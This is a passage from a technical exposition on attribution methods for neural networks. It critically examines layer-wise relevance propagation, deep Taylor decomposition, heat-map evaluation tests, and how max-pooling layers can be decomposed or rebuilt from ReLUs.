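In the small network with the z-plus rule, $h_1$ receives 1/4 of the output's relevance and passes all of it to $x_1$. The other 3/4 goes to $h_2$, which passes 2/3 of it to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. The walks have relevances of 1/4 for $x_1$ through $h_1$, 1/2 for $x_1$ through $h_2$, and 1/4 for $x_2$ through $h_2$. Adding the relevances of the walks that start at each input gives 3/4 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$, which are their contributions of 3 and 1 divided by the output of 4.

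The arithmetic is the same as for probabilities, except that the fractions can be negative. LRP's backward pass corresponds to a standard algorithm that sums over all walks without listing them. Summing only over walks that pass through two chosen neurons gives the relevance that flows through both. Several earlier variants of LRP compute sums of this kind. The framework clarifies what a rule computes, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another, because it accepts any rule whose fractions add up to 1.

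Xiong and colleagues tested these joint relevances by removing neurons. For two groups A and B in different layers, they calculated

$$f(x) - f_{\setminus A}(x) - f_{\setminus B}(x) + f_{\setminus A, B}(x),$$

where the subscripts show which groups they had removed. The result is zero if the effects of A and B simply add. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers, the joint relevance of pairs of hidden neurons had a correlation of 0.95 with this quantity, compared with 0.46 when they added the two neurons' separate LRP relevances. For pairs of channels (sets of neurons that share a filter) in VGG16, the figures were 0.53 and almost zero, averaged over 100 photographs. Separate relevances were never meant to measure interactions, so the low baseline is unsurprising. The correlation of 0.95 is still impressive for a method that removes nothing, and the drop to 0.53 shows how much less reliable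 it is in a large convolutional network.

They also built an example in which conservation matters. A recurrent network processed a sequence of 100 inputs, and only the input at step 80 determined the answer. When the fractions at each step added up to 1, that input received by far the most relevance. With an alpha-beta rule set to α = 1.5 and β = 0, which breaks the requirement that α − β = 1, relevance grew with each step backwards, and the earliest inputs appeared to matter most even though they carried no information.

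## Whether the layer-by-layer explanations hold up

Deep Taylor decomposition gave LRP a mathematical derivation, and later writers relied on it. A 2022 overview of explanation methods praised LRP for its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote this sentence in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and then examine the derivation.

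### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for the heat maps has four premises and a conclusion.

1. At a root point, a first-order Taylor expansion divides a function's output among its inputs. If the function is affine between the root and the input, there is no remainder.
2. Finding a good root for a whole network is impractical, but one can expand the relevance of each neuron separately, as a function of the layer below.
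3. For a ReLU neuron, a formula gives a root among the permitted inputs, and this root leads to a propagation rule.
4. In a deep network, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, so the formulas for one layer apply to every layer.
5. The heat map is therefore the result of a chain of exact Taylor expansions, and its values are contributions to the output.

The argument works for one hidden layer whose activations are simply added up, because each neuron's expansion is exact, but it runs into problems in deeper networks. Sixt and Landgraf also point out that no set of axioms singles out the method, and that its inventors justified the layer-by-layer expansion only loosely, by analogy with divide-and-conquer algorithms.

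### Roots in the wrong region

Expanding one neuron at a time doesn't avoid the tiny affine regions of a deep network. A single neuron has only two affine regions, but the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on all the layers above it, so it has their kinks as well. Sixt and Landgraf prove that a valid root for a layer's relevance must lie in the region where the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, is affine. Working layer by layer therefore doesn't enlarge the area that may contain a valid root.

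The propagation rules do not ensure that the root stays in the same region as the input. The assumption that relevance is activation times a constant could hold locally, but only if the root stays in that region. Sixt and Landgraf note that no constant can hold for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. Keeping the biases at or below zero does not make the all-zero input a valid root either. If every bias is −1, the network outputs zero at that input but is also flat around it, so the all-zero input lies in a different region from any input with a positive output.

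To see how often the rules violate the condition, they built a network with ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, with random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with outputs above 0.1, computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have the same gradient, so a root with a different gradient violates the condition. All four rules they tested produced some violations. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. With the same rule, 13.85% of the roots produced exactly the same network output as the input, so the difference between those roots and their inputs can't explain the output.

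Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the true number of violations could be higher. The network was small and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about real image classifiers. But one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and larger networks usually have many more regions.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose the roots do stay in the right region. If they are also constant within each region, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole chain of expansions reduces to

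$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With the all-zero image as the root and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. Fixed roots are a perfectly reasonable choice, since one would need to search only once per region, but they lead back to the noisy gradient that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

If the root instead moves with the input, the expansion in the layer below also has to differentiate the root. Take two hidden neurons $a_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $a_2 = \max(0, x_2)$ and the output $a_1 + a_2$. At x = (2, 1) the output is 3, and the natural contributions are 2 and 1. But the output is also zero at the point $(k a_2, -k a_2)$ for any number k. Expanding there gives the hidden relevances

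$$R_1 = a_1 - k a_2, \qquad R_2 = (1 + k)\, a_2.$$

The slope of $R_2$ is now 1 + k instead of 1, and the extra k comes entirely from moving the root. We can expand $R_1$ at the input $(k x_2, x_2)$ and $R_2$ at $(x_1, 0)$, where each is zero. The contributions are (2 − k, 1 + k). For k = 0, 1 and 2 they are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), and every step is exact. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify almost any explanation.

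Allowing only activations that a ReLU can produce would restore the natural answer in this example, because the root $(k a_2, -k a_2)$ contains a negative activation unless k is zero. The restriction doesn't settle the matter in general, since many neurons have several permitted roots. Sixt and Landgraf also regard it as a recommendation rather than part of the theory, and observe that the later gamma rule can break it. "Any explanation" is therefore too strong for the 2015 rules, which follow from particular search directions, but it fairly describes the theory without them. In a 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues even advised users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

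Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions, so any point could serve as a root. But each layer's expansion would then differentiate the result of the expansion above it, so a network with n layers would require derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) gives a newer derivation that does not use Taylor expansions. It treats relevance as a flow through the network and gives each neuron a reference that specifies how the neuron should split its relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri show that exactly one flow conserves the output and has zero relative entropy (a measure of how far two distributions differ) from the reference. This flow is the z-plus rule if the reference is the positive terms of each weighted sum,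 and the basic rule if the reference is all the terms with their signs. The theorem gives conservation a firm basis, but Gibaru and Nyiri state that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful heat map, so experiments are still needed to judge whether a rule is good.

### How the class disappears

A more damaging objection applies to the z-plus rule however one derives it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, look at the fraction of its relevance that each neuron passes to each neuron in the layer below. For a given image, the fractions between two layers form a matrix with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. Under the z-plus rule, no entry is negative and each column adds up to 1. Explaining a different class changes the relevance that enters at the top but not the matrices, because the image is the same.

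Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix A:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3 \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.583&0.556\\0.417&0.444\end{pmatrix},\quad A^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.572&0.570\\0.428&0.430\end{pmatrix}.$$

If "cat" sends all its relevance to the first top neuron and "dog" sends all of its relevance to the second, the columns of the matrix product are the two explanations. They rank the inputs differently after one layer but are almost identical after five. This happens because each multiplication replaces the columns with averages of the previous ones, which moves them closer together. The product therefore approaches a rank-one matrix, in which all columns are multiples of one column.

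Sixt and colleagues prove that this also happens when the matrices differ, provided they approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Once the product has rank one, the layers above can change only the scale of the heat map and perhaps its sign. Normalising the map for display removes the scale.

Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^2 = \begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

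also add up to 1, but they move apart, at the price of ever larger values that cancel. This resembles what Sixt and colleagues found for the alpha-beta rule. With large enough α and β the map kept its dependence on the upper layers but became noisy, whereas with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 it still converged.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how far convergence goes in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured it on a small six-layer network and on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. They put random relevance vectors into a chosen layer and calculated how similar their directions became further down. On both ImageNet classifiers, every method with modified backward rules converged except DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z-plus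 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but lets each influence the other as it works backward through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the loss of negative relevance causes the convergence, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

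### Two replies to the rank-one argument

One remedy is to use the z-plus rule only in the convolutional layers. Fully connected layers mix information from the whole image and converge fastest, whereas convolutions mix only neighbouring positions. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and found that the heat maps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this result but note that the convolutional layers still produce a nearly fixed pattern, which the layers above can only strengthen or weaken in different places. If the last convolutional layer has an 8×8 grid, the map can change with the class only at that coarse resolution.

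In 2022, Arras and colleagues replied more directly by testing LRP on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the object each question concerns is known. The z-plus maps marked the right objects very well, so the researchers suggested that the loss of information might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same design as Arras and colleagues', with similar accuracy (93.47% versus 93.3%), and compared 1,000 heat maps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one, for example "cube" instead of "sphere", didn't visibly change the map, but asking a different question did. This is because the network attaches a representation of the question to the image features halfway through its layers, so the activations there already depend on which object the question is about. The maps therefore reflect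 the question but not the answer, and checking only whether they mark the right object doesn't reveal this.

### Randomising the weights

A simpler check, which needs no theory, is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers. This makes its predictions meaningless, so an explanation of them should change. Researchers usually randomize the last layer first, then work down one layer at a time, comparing each new heat map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced this test in 2018, reported that the heat maps barely changed for guided backpropagation, a relative of the deconvolutional network that discards negative signals on the way down. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor the training data, can produce similar pictures.

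Sixt and colleagues found that the z-plus rule, deep Taylor decomposition and several other methods also fail this test. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z-plus map but left its pattern intact, as expected from the rank-one argument. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and reported the greater of the two similarities.

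*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises a criticism of this test by Binder and colleagues, who showed that randomising from the top down leaves the strongly active neurons strongly active with high probability. For example, if two lower neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1 and the weights above them become random, the first will usually still contribute far more than the second, so a correct division of the new output could look much like the original division. Binder and colleagues also found that the test ranks methods differently from tests that remove parts of the image. Other researchers found that the outcome depends on the network's task and on how one prepares the maps before comparing them.

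These objections make the test a poor way to rank explanation methods, but they don't show that the z-plus rule works. The rule's maps for two different classes hardly differ, and comparing them doesn't involve changing the trained network.

Zheng and colleagues propose another reason why the maps are stable. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the image, so the sum of many active neurons' weight vectors points roughly towards the image itself. Backward signals of both signs would make these vectors cancel, but methods that discard negative signals let them add up. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons, the result approaches a copy of the input. This explains why the maps look convincing even without training. They interpret the maps as showing which information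 from the input the network uses, rather than as scores for the pixels. This interpretation is useful, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that the pixel values are shares of the output.

### A distractor in a linear model

Kindermans and colleagues asked whether such methods distinguish signal from noise at all, even in a linear model. They treated each layer's input as a signal, which the network wants to detect, plus a distractor, which it has to cancel. Suppose the signal is s, the distractor is d, and the two inputs are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The model that recovers the signal is

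$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

For a signal s = 2 and a distractor d = 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. Gradient times input gives contributions of 5 and −3. If the distractor rises to 30, the contributions become 32 and −30, although the output is still 2. The second input contains only the distractor, yet it is assigned a large contribution.

Sixt and colleagues describe the correction that Kindermans and colleagues proposed, which estimates the direction of the signal from the data:

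$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x]\, w}{w^\top \operatorname{cov}[x]\, w},$$

where w holds the weights and cov[x] describes how the inputs vary together. If s and d are independent, this gives a = (1, 0), which is exactly how the signal enters the inputs. Multiplying each weight by its entry in a, and then by the output, gives contributions of 2 and 0.

Whether 5 and −3 were wrong depends on the question being asked. The model does subtract the second input, so changing that input would change the output. The corrected values show where the signal is in the data, and the same model would have different corrected values on different data. In deep networks, the correction also has the rank-one problem. Estimating a pulls it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so different neurons get similar estimated directions. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the version using the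 products of weights and directions must converge, but it did in their experiments.

### What pixel-flipping measures

Most comparisons of heat maps rely on pixel-flipping, which Samek and colleagues developed in 2015 from Bach and colleagues' digit experiment. The method ranks the regions of an image by relevance, replaces the most relevant region with something uninformative, records the network's score, and continues down the list. A ranking is better if the score falls faster. Lee and Millan Arias's blurring test is a version of this method. Gibaru and Nyiri measure the same area between two curves, but blur 16×16-pixel squares.

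Pixel-flipping has the advantage of testing a heat map against the network instead of against a person's idea of the object. But it uses only the order of the regions. Two regions with relevances of 9 and 1 produce the same curve as two with 5.1 and 4.9, so the test can't check the sizes of the shares, which distinguish a decomposition from a ranking. It also has trouble with redundant evidence. If an image contains two cats and either is enough for a high score, blurring one changes the score little, however relevant that cat is.

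Partly blurred photographs also differ from anything in the training data, so the score may fall partly because the image is strange and not only because evidence is missing. Sarpong and Commey count such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of misleading attributions. They report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful. Different methods also produce different explanations of the same prediction. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

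### Heat maps for the top two classes

Gibaru and Nyiri ran pixel-flipping and a test of class sensitivity on the same network, VGG-16, with its usual ImageNet weights. They compared six rules that conserve the output, three of them new. In the first new rule, an activity-weighted version of the alpha-beta rule, more active neurons send a larger share of their relevance to their positive terms. The second, Sinkhorn propagation, adjusts the flow through the whole network at once to keep it close to the forward contributions. The third is a variant of Sinkhorn propagation that also accounts for negative contributions.

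To measure class sensitivity, they explained both the predicted class and the runner-up on 50 photographs, ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, and calculated the rank correlation between the two maps. The other columns come from 200 photographs. A random map had a blurring score of −0.001.

| Rule | Blurring score (higher is better) | Rank correlation, top two classes | Share of output left to the biases |
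|---|---|---|---|
| basic rule | 0.053 | 0.76 | 92% |
| z-plus | 0.431 | 1.00 | 16% |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 1.00 | 32% |
| alpha-beta, activity-weighted | 0.419 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Sinkhorn with negative terms | 0.427 | 1.00 | 40% |

The only rule that clearly distinguishes the two classes does little better than chance at pixel-flipping, and the rules with the best blurring scores rank the pixels almost identically for both classes. Some agreement is legitimate, since the top two classes can be similar and share much of their evidence, and absolute values hide changes of sign. But maps whose correlation rounds to 1.00 can reveal almost nothing about why the network preferred one class to the other. Because pixel-flipping depends only on the order of the regions, a z-plus map for the runner-up would probably have scored about as well as the map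 for the prediction. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the blurring score rewards maps that cover the object.

This experiment applied each rule to the entire network, so the results don't apply to the mixtures that use the basic rule in the fully connected layers. They do confirm, with newer rules, that including some negative relevance isn't enough to keep information about the class in the map.

The basic rule leaves little of the output to attribute to the pixels, and it is less stable than the z-plus rule and the two alpha-beta rules. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which barely changed the network's score. The basic rule's maps changed by 1.5%, while the other three rules' maps changed by between 0.06% and 0.11%.

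The ranking of the rules also changes with the architecture. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, has both positive and negative hidden activations and adds each block's input to its output. When both terms in this sum are negative, the z-plus rule has no term to assign relevance to, and it loses a median of 45% of the output over the whole network. Assigning the relevance to the negative terms in these cases restores conservation and gives a blurring score of 0.216. The basic rule, which was by far the worst on VGG-16, also scores 0.216. The activity-weighted rule does best, with 0.249. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which shared first place on VGG-16, still conserves the output, but only because large positive and negative relevances cancel. Their absolute values add up to a median of 21 times the output.

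## Why max-pooling has no simple additive form

The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. An average-pooling layer computes such a sum, so the rules apply to it directly. A max-pooling layer takes a maximum instead, which can be rewritten with sums and ReLUs in several ways that lead to different explanations.

### Fixed weights and changing weights

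For the window (1, 5, 2, 4), average pooling adds the terms 0.25, 1.25, 0.5 and 1. Its weights are the same for every image, so one can merge the layer with the convolution that follows. For example, averaging over separate 2×2 windows and then applying a 3×3 filter is the same as applying one 6×6 filter in steps of two pixels, where each of the 3×3 filter's nine weights is divided by 4 and repeated in a 2×2 block.

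We can also write the maximum as a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the input. For the window (1, 5, 2, 4), the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0). If the first value rises from 1 to 6, they become (1, 0, 0, 0).

The test that ruled out an additive split of the product $x_1x_2$ also works here. If max(x, y) were a function of x plus a function of y, then max(1, 1) + max(0, 0) would equal max(1, 0) + max(0, 1), but the first sum is 1 and the second is 2. The part that doesn't fit is easy to isolate:

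$$\max(x, y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}.$$

For two values, max-pooling is average pooling plus an interaction term equal to half the distance between the values. At (5, 4), the average is 4.5 and the interaction is 0.5, while at (5, 0) both are 2.5.

### How many linear pieces

Max-pooling selects the neuron with the largest value in each window, and the layer has one linear piece for every possible combination of selected neurons. When windows don't overlap, the selection in one doesn't restrict the selection in another, so m windows of four values have $4^m$ possible combinations. A 16×16 grid with 2×2 windows has 64 windows, and so $4^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, linear pieces.

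When windows overlap, some combinations of winners are impossible. For example, a grid of three rows and two columns has two overlapping 2×2 windows, which share the middle row. Each window has four possible winners, which would give 16 pairs. But if one shared value wins the upper window, the other shared value can't win the lower one, except in a tie. This rules out two pairs and leaves 14.

*Enumeration of max-pooling responses with generalized permutohedra* (Escobar, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion for which combinations of window maxima can occur together. If an arrow runs from each window's maximum to every other value in that window, the combination is possible exactly when the arrows don't form a loop. In a 3×3 grid with four overlapping 2×2 windows, for example, the middle values of the four sides can't each be the maximum of the next window clockwise, because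 each would have to be larger than the next middle value all the way round.

They also derive a formula for the number of pieces when 2×2 windows move one step at a time across a grid with three rows:

| Grid | Overlapping windows | Combinations of winners | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×2 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3×3 | 4 | 256 | 150 |
| 3×4 | 6 | 4,096 | 1,536 |
| 3×5 | 8 | 65,536 | 15,594 |

Each additional column multiplies the number of pieces by about 10. Overlap therefore rules out many combinations, but it also allows more windows. A 3×4 grid fits only two non-overlapping 2×2 windows, which would give 16 pieces instead of 1,536.

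### Building the maximum from ReLUs

A ReLU also takes a maximum, max(0, z), but it compares z only with the constant zero, so when z is larger, no other neuron could be assigned a share of the output. In a pooling window, all the values being compared come from neurons, so more than one neuron could be assigned a share. Replacing the pooling layer with ordinary ReLU neurons and applying the usual rules to them might avoid this problem.

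Šíma and Cabessa (2025), in *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*, show how to do this for non-negative inputs, which is what a pooling layer receives from the ReLUs below it. They start from

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If x is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. For n numbers, the network compares the values in pairs, then compares the larger values from those pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes n neurons in $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up and the layer count includes the output layer but not the inputs. All weights are 1 or −1, and connections may skip layers.

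For a 2×2 window, the neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x_2 + h_1) - (x_4 + h_2)\big),$$

and an output neuron that computes $x_4 + h_2 + h_3$. For (1, 5, 2, 4), both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero and $h_3$ is 1, so the output is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. This takes four neurons in 2 + 1 = 3 layers. A 3×3 window has nine values, one too many for three rounds, so it needs nine neurons in 4 + 1 = 5 layers.

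Šíma and Cabessa also prove that no two-layer network can compute the maximum of more than two non-negative numbers. In a two-layer network, each hidden neuron switches on or off along a flat plane, and the gradient jumps by the same amount everywhere on that plane. On the plane $x_1 = x_2$, the gradient of max($x_1, x_2, x_3$) jumps where $x_3$ is smaller than the other two, but not where $x_3$ is the largest, because there the output is $x_3$ on both sides. Three layers are therefore the minimum for a 2×2 window.

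For a 3×3 window, the two theorems leave a gap between three and five layers. Šíma and Cabessa named extending their lower bound to greater depths as the main open problem, in line with an earlier conjecture, now disproved, that the required depth grows with the logarithm of n. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, or three layers counting the output. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, reports that computer-assisted proofs then extended this to twelve numbers, which covers the nine in a 3×3 window. Finally, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough for any n. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, but it contains two different proofs, one of which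 also has a machine-checkable version, and they know of two other groups with proofs of the same result.

### Why a shallower formula explains less

The shallow networks are a poor basis for an explanation, because they rely on large terms that cancel. Bakaev and colleagues write the maximum of five numbers as half of a sum with nine terms, five added and four subtracted, each of which is itself a maximum of sums of pairs. At (5, 1, 2, 4, 3) their formula gives

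$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 6 + 7 + 9 + 6 - 7 - 9 - 6 - 6) = 5.$$

Eight of the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the 10, which is twice the largest input. A rule that uses only positive terms would still pass relevance through all five of them.

Fewer layers also tend to require more neurons. For six numbers, Myrisiotis gives an explicit network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 neurons. The tournament needs six neurons in total, but it uses connections that skip layers. The smallest network with two hidden layers is unknown. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that at any fixed depth of three or more layers, the network's size must grow faster than n.

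The shallower constructions also need fractional weights, such as the multiples of 1/6 in Myrisiotis's network. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* that networks restricted to integer weights need $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hidden layers to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers.

### One function, several explanations

Even for two numbers, the maximum can be written in more than one way. Šíma and Cabessa use y + ReLU(x − y), while Bakaev and colleagues use x + ReLU(y − x). Both equal max(x, y) for every input, but the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among the positive terms only, gives different results for the two formulas.

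When x = 5 and y = 4, the formula x + ReLU(y − x) gives the maximum as 5 + 0. All of the output is credited to x, so the contributions are (5, 0). The formula y + ReLU(x − y) gives 4 + 1. The 4 is credited to y, and the 1 is credited to x because x is the only positive term inside the ReLU. The contributions are now (1, 4), so the smaller input gets most of the credit.

Averaging the two formulas gives one that treats both inputs alike. Another possibility comes from a second construction by Šíma and Cabessa, which first sets every losing value to zero. For each input it computes

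$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_j - w \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j)\Big),$$

and a final step combines the results so that tied winners don't count twice. With w = 10, the input 5 stays 5, and the input 4 becomes ReLU(4 − 10) = 0. This works only if w is large enough for the gap between the two largest values. For 32-bit integers, the four-layer version needs weights of 65,536.

| Formula for max(x, y) | z-plus at (5, 4) | z-plus at (4, 5) |
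|---|---|---|
| x + ReLU(y − x) | (5, 0) | (4, 1) |
| y + ReLU(x − y) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) |
| average of the two | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| set the loser to zero first | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

All four rows are conservative and positive, so we can't use these properties to choose between them. The results in the third row are also the Shapley values for a reference of (0, 0), because each of the first two formulas corresponds to switching on the inputs in one order, and the Shapley value averages over the orders.

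In a larger window, the result also depends on the order in which the tournament compares the values. For (1, 5, 2, 4), the network above outputs 4 + 0 + 1, and the z-plus rule gives (0, 1, 0, 4). If the network processes the same window in reverse order, the contributions are (1, 4, 0, 0). The largest value, 5, receives 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, although the image and the function are the same.

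Gradient times input avoids this problem because a derivative depends on the function, not on how it is written. At (5, 4), all four formulas give (5, 0). The problem affects only methods that work through the formula step by step, such as the layer-wise rules. In practice, these methods usually treat a pooling layer as a single unit with its own redistribution rule, which means choosing a rule instead of a formula.

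### Maximum and sum cannot trade places

A convolution after a pooling layer adds up several channels. With average pooling, adding first and pooling first give the same result. If a window has the values (3, 0) in one channel and (0, 3) in another, the two averages add up to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and the average of the summed values (3, 3) is also 3.

With max-pooling, the order of pooling and summing matters. The sum of the maxima is 3 + 3 = 6, but the maximum of the sums is max(3, 3) = 3. Pooling first never gives the smaller result, because each channel's maximum can come from a different position, whereas summing first means that all the channels' values come from the same position.

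Max-pooling is a serious obstacle to decomposing a network part by part. Suppose we split the activations (3, 3) into a part (3, 0) from an object and a part (0, 3) from the background. Pooling each part separately gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6, but the network's pooled activation is 3. An exact decomposition of the layer below therefore doesn't automatically give an exact decomposition of the layer above.

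It is possible to turn a sum of maxima into a single maximum, but only by listing every combination:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_3, x_4) = \max(x_1 + x_3,\; x_1 + x_4,\; x_2 + x_3,\; x_2 + x_4).$$

Bakaev and colleagues use this identity in their construction. In a convolutional network, the number of weighted sums to compare grows quickly. If a 3×3 filter with positive weights covers nine pooled values from separate 2×2 windows, its output is the maximum of $4^9$ = 262,144 weighted sums. If some weights are negative, the output is the difference between two maxima of weighted sums.

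However, a ReLU can be applied before or after max-pooling with the same result, because it never reverses the order of two values. With average pooling, the results can differ. Averaging 3 and −3 and then applying a ReLU gives 0, but applying the ReLU first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5.

### Ties and lost values

Gradient times input changes abruptly when the largest activation switches from one neuron to another, as the earlier example of max($x_1$, $x_2$) showed. In a deep network, the two neurons can have different receptive fields, so a tiny change in the image can move the relevance to a different part of the image while barely changing the score.

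At an exact tie, the gradient doesn't exist. For (5, 5), any weights a and 1 − a between 0 and 1 give contributions that add up to 5, and software has to use one such pair. If it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, as is common, then x + ReLU(y − x) gives (5, 0) and y + ReLU(x − y) gives (0, 5), so at a tie even gradient times input depends on the formula. Ties between zeros are harmless because there is no output to divide. Ties between positive values can occur in a uniformly coloured area of a drawing, where the same filter is applied to identical patches at neighbouring positions.

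Shapley values divide the maximum of two non-negative inputs in a way that changes continuously with the inputs. The smaller input receives half of its own value, and the larger input receives the rest of the output. When both inputs are 5, each receives 2.5. However, the smaller input receives a share even though a small change to it would not affect the output.

It is unclear whether the non-maximum inputs in a max-pooling window should receive a share of the output, because their values can't be recovered from it. The windows (1, 5, 2, 4), (0, 0, 5, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) all give 5. The output also doesn't show where the maximum was, so a backward pass needs either a record of its position or the original activations. Average pooling loses information too, but a backward pass can still use the weight 1/4 for every position without knowing the input values.

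The smaller values in a pool also limit how far the output falls when the largest is removed. Removing the 5 from (5, 4) lowers the output by only 1, to 4, even though gradient times input attributes the whole output to the 5. Removing the 4 changes nothing. These effects correctly measure what removal does, but they add up to 1, so they can't serve as shares of the original output, 5.

### What remains exact

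For a single input, the output can still be written as an exact sum. The maximum satisfies max(tx) = t max(x) for every positive number t, so the gradient-times-input terms still add up to the output in a network without biases. For example, if a network outputs twice the maximum of one window minus the maximum of another, the windows (1, 5, 2, 4) and (3, 0, 1, 2) give 10 − 3 = 7. The 5 contributes 10, the 3 contributes −3, and the other six values contribute nothing. Pooling adds no biases, and Brunck and colleagues note that a ReLU network that computes the maximum never needs them.

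The weights behind these contributions apply only while the same values win, and the list of contributions doesn't show how close the others came.

A single formula for all inputs exists, but its terms are not contributions of single pixels. Bakaev and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Wang and Sun that covers every function a ReLU network can compute, with or without max-pooling. Any such function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. The best known upper bound on the number of terms grows like $p^{n+1}$, where p is the number of different affine functions across the network's pieces. For an image with thousands of pixels, that bound is far too large to be practical.

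## How contributions are passed back through pooling

At a max-pooling layer, a backward pass has one number for each window and must assign it to the neurons in that window. The layer-wise rules for weighted sums with fixed weights don't cover this step, because the maximum isn't such a sum. The first influential solution came from a method for visualizing neurons, which wasn't designed to divide an output into contributions.

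### Switches

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a given neuron in a high layer. They ran the photograph through the network, set all the other activations in that layer to zero, and passed the remaining one back to the pixels through a deconvolutional network. At each layer, this network undoes the pooling, sets negative values to zero, and applies the transposed filters. Applying the transposed filters sends a neuron's value back along the weights that carried its input.

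Undoing max pooling requires knowing where the maximum was in each window. Zeiler and Fergus record this position during the forward pass and call it a switch. When a value is passed back, it goes to the recorded position and the rest of the window gets zeros. In the window (4, 3, 1, 0), the switch is the first position, so a value of 2 from the layer above becomes (2, 0, 0, 0).

For each filter, Zeiler and Fergus drew the nine strongest activations they found in a set of validation images. The pictures showed that one filter in the fifth layer was reacting to the grass in the background of nine image patches that seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across some photographs and found that a filter's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its picture. This is good evidence that the pictures identify the region the filter responds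 to. The pictures also revealed artefacts in an earlier network, caused by first-layer filters that moved in steps of four pixels. Smaller filters with steps of two improved the classification.

The switches come from one photograph, so each picture resembles a small piece of it. Zeiler and Fergus's *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) shows the effect of the switches. The reconstructions kept many of the input image's edges with max-pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no winning position to record.

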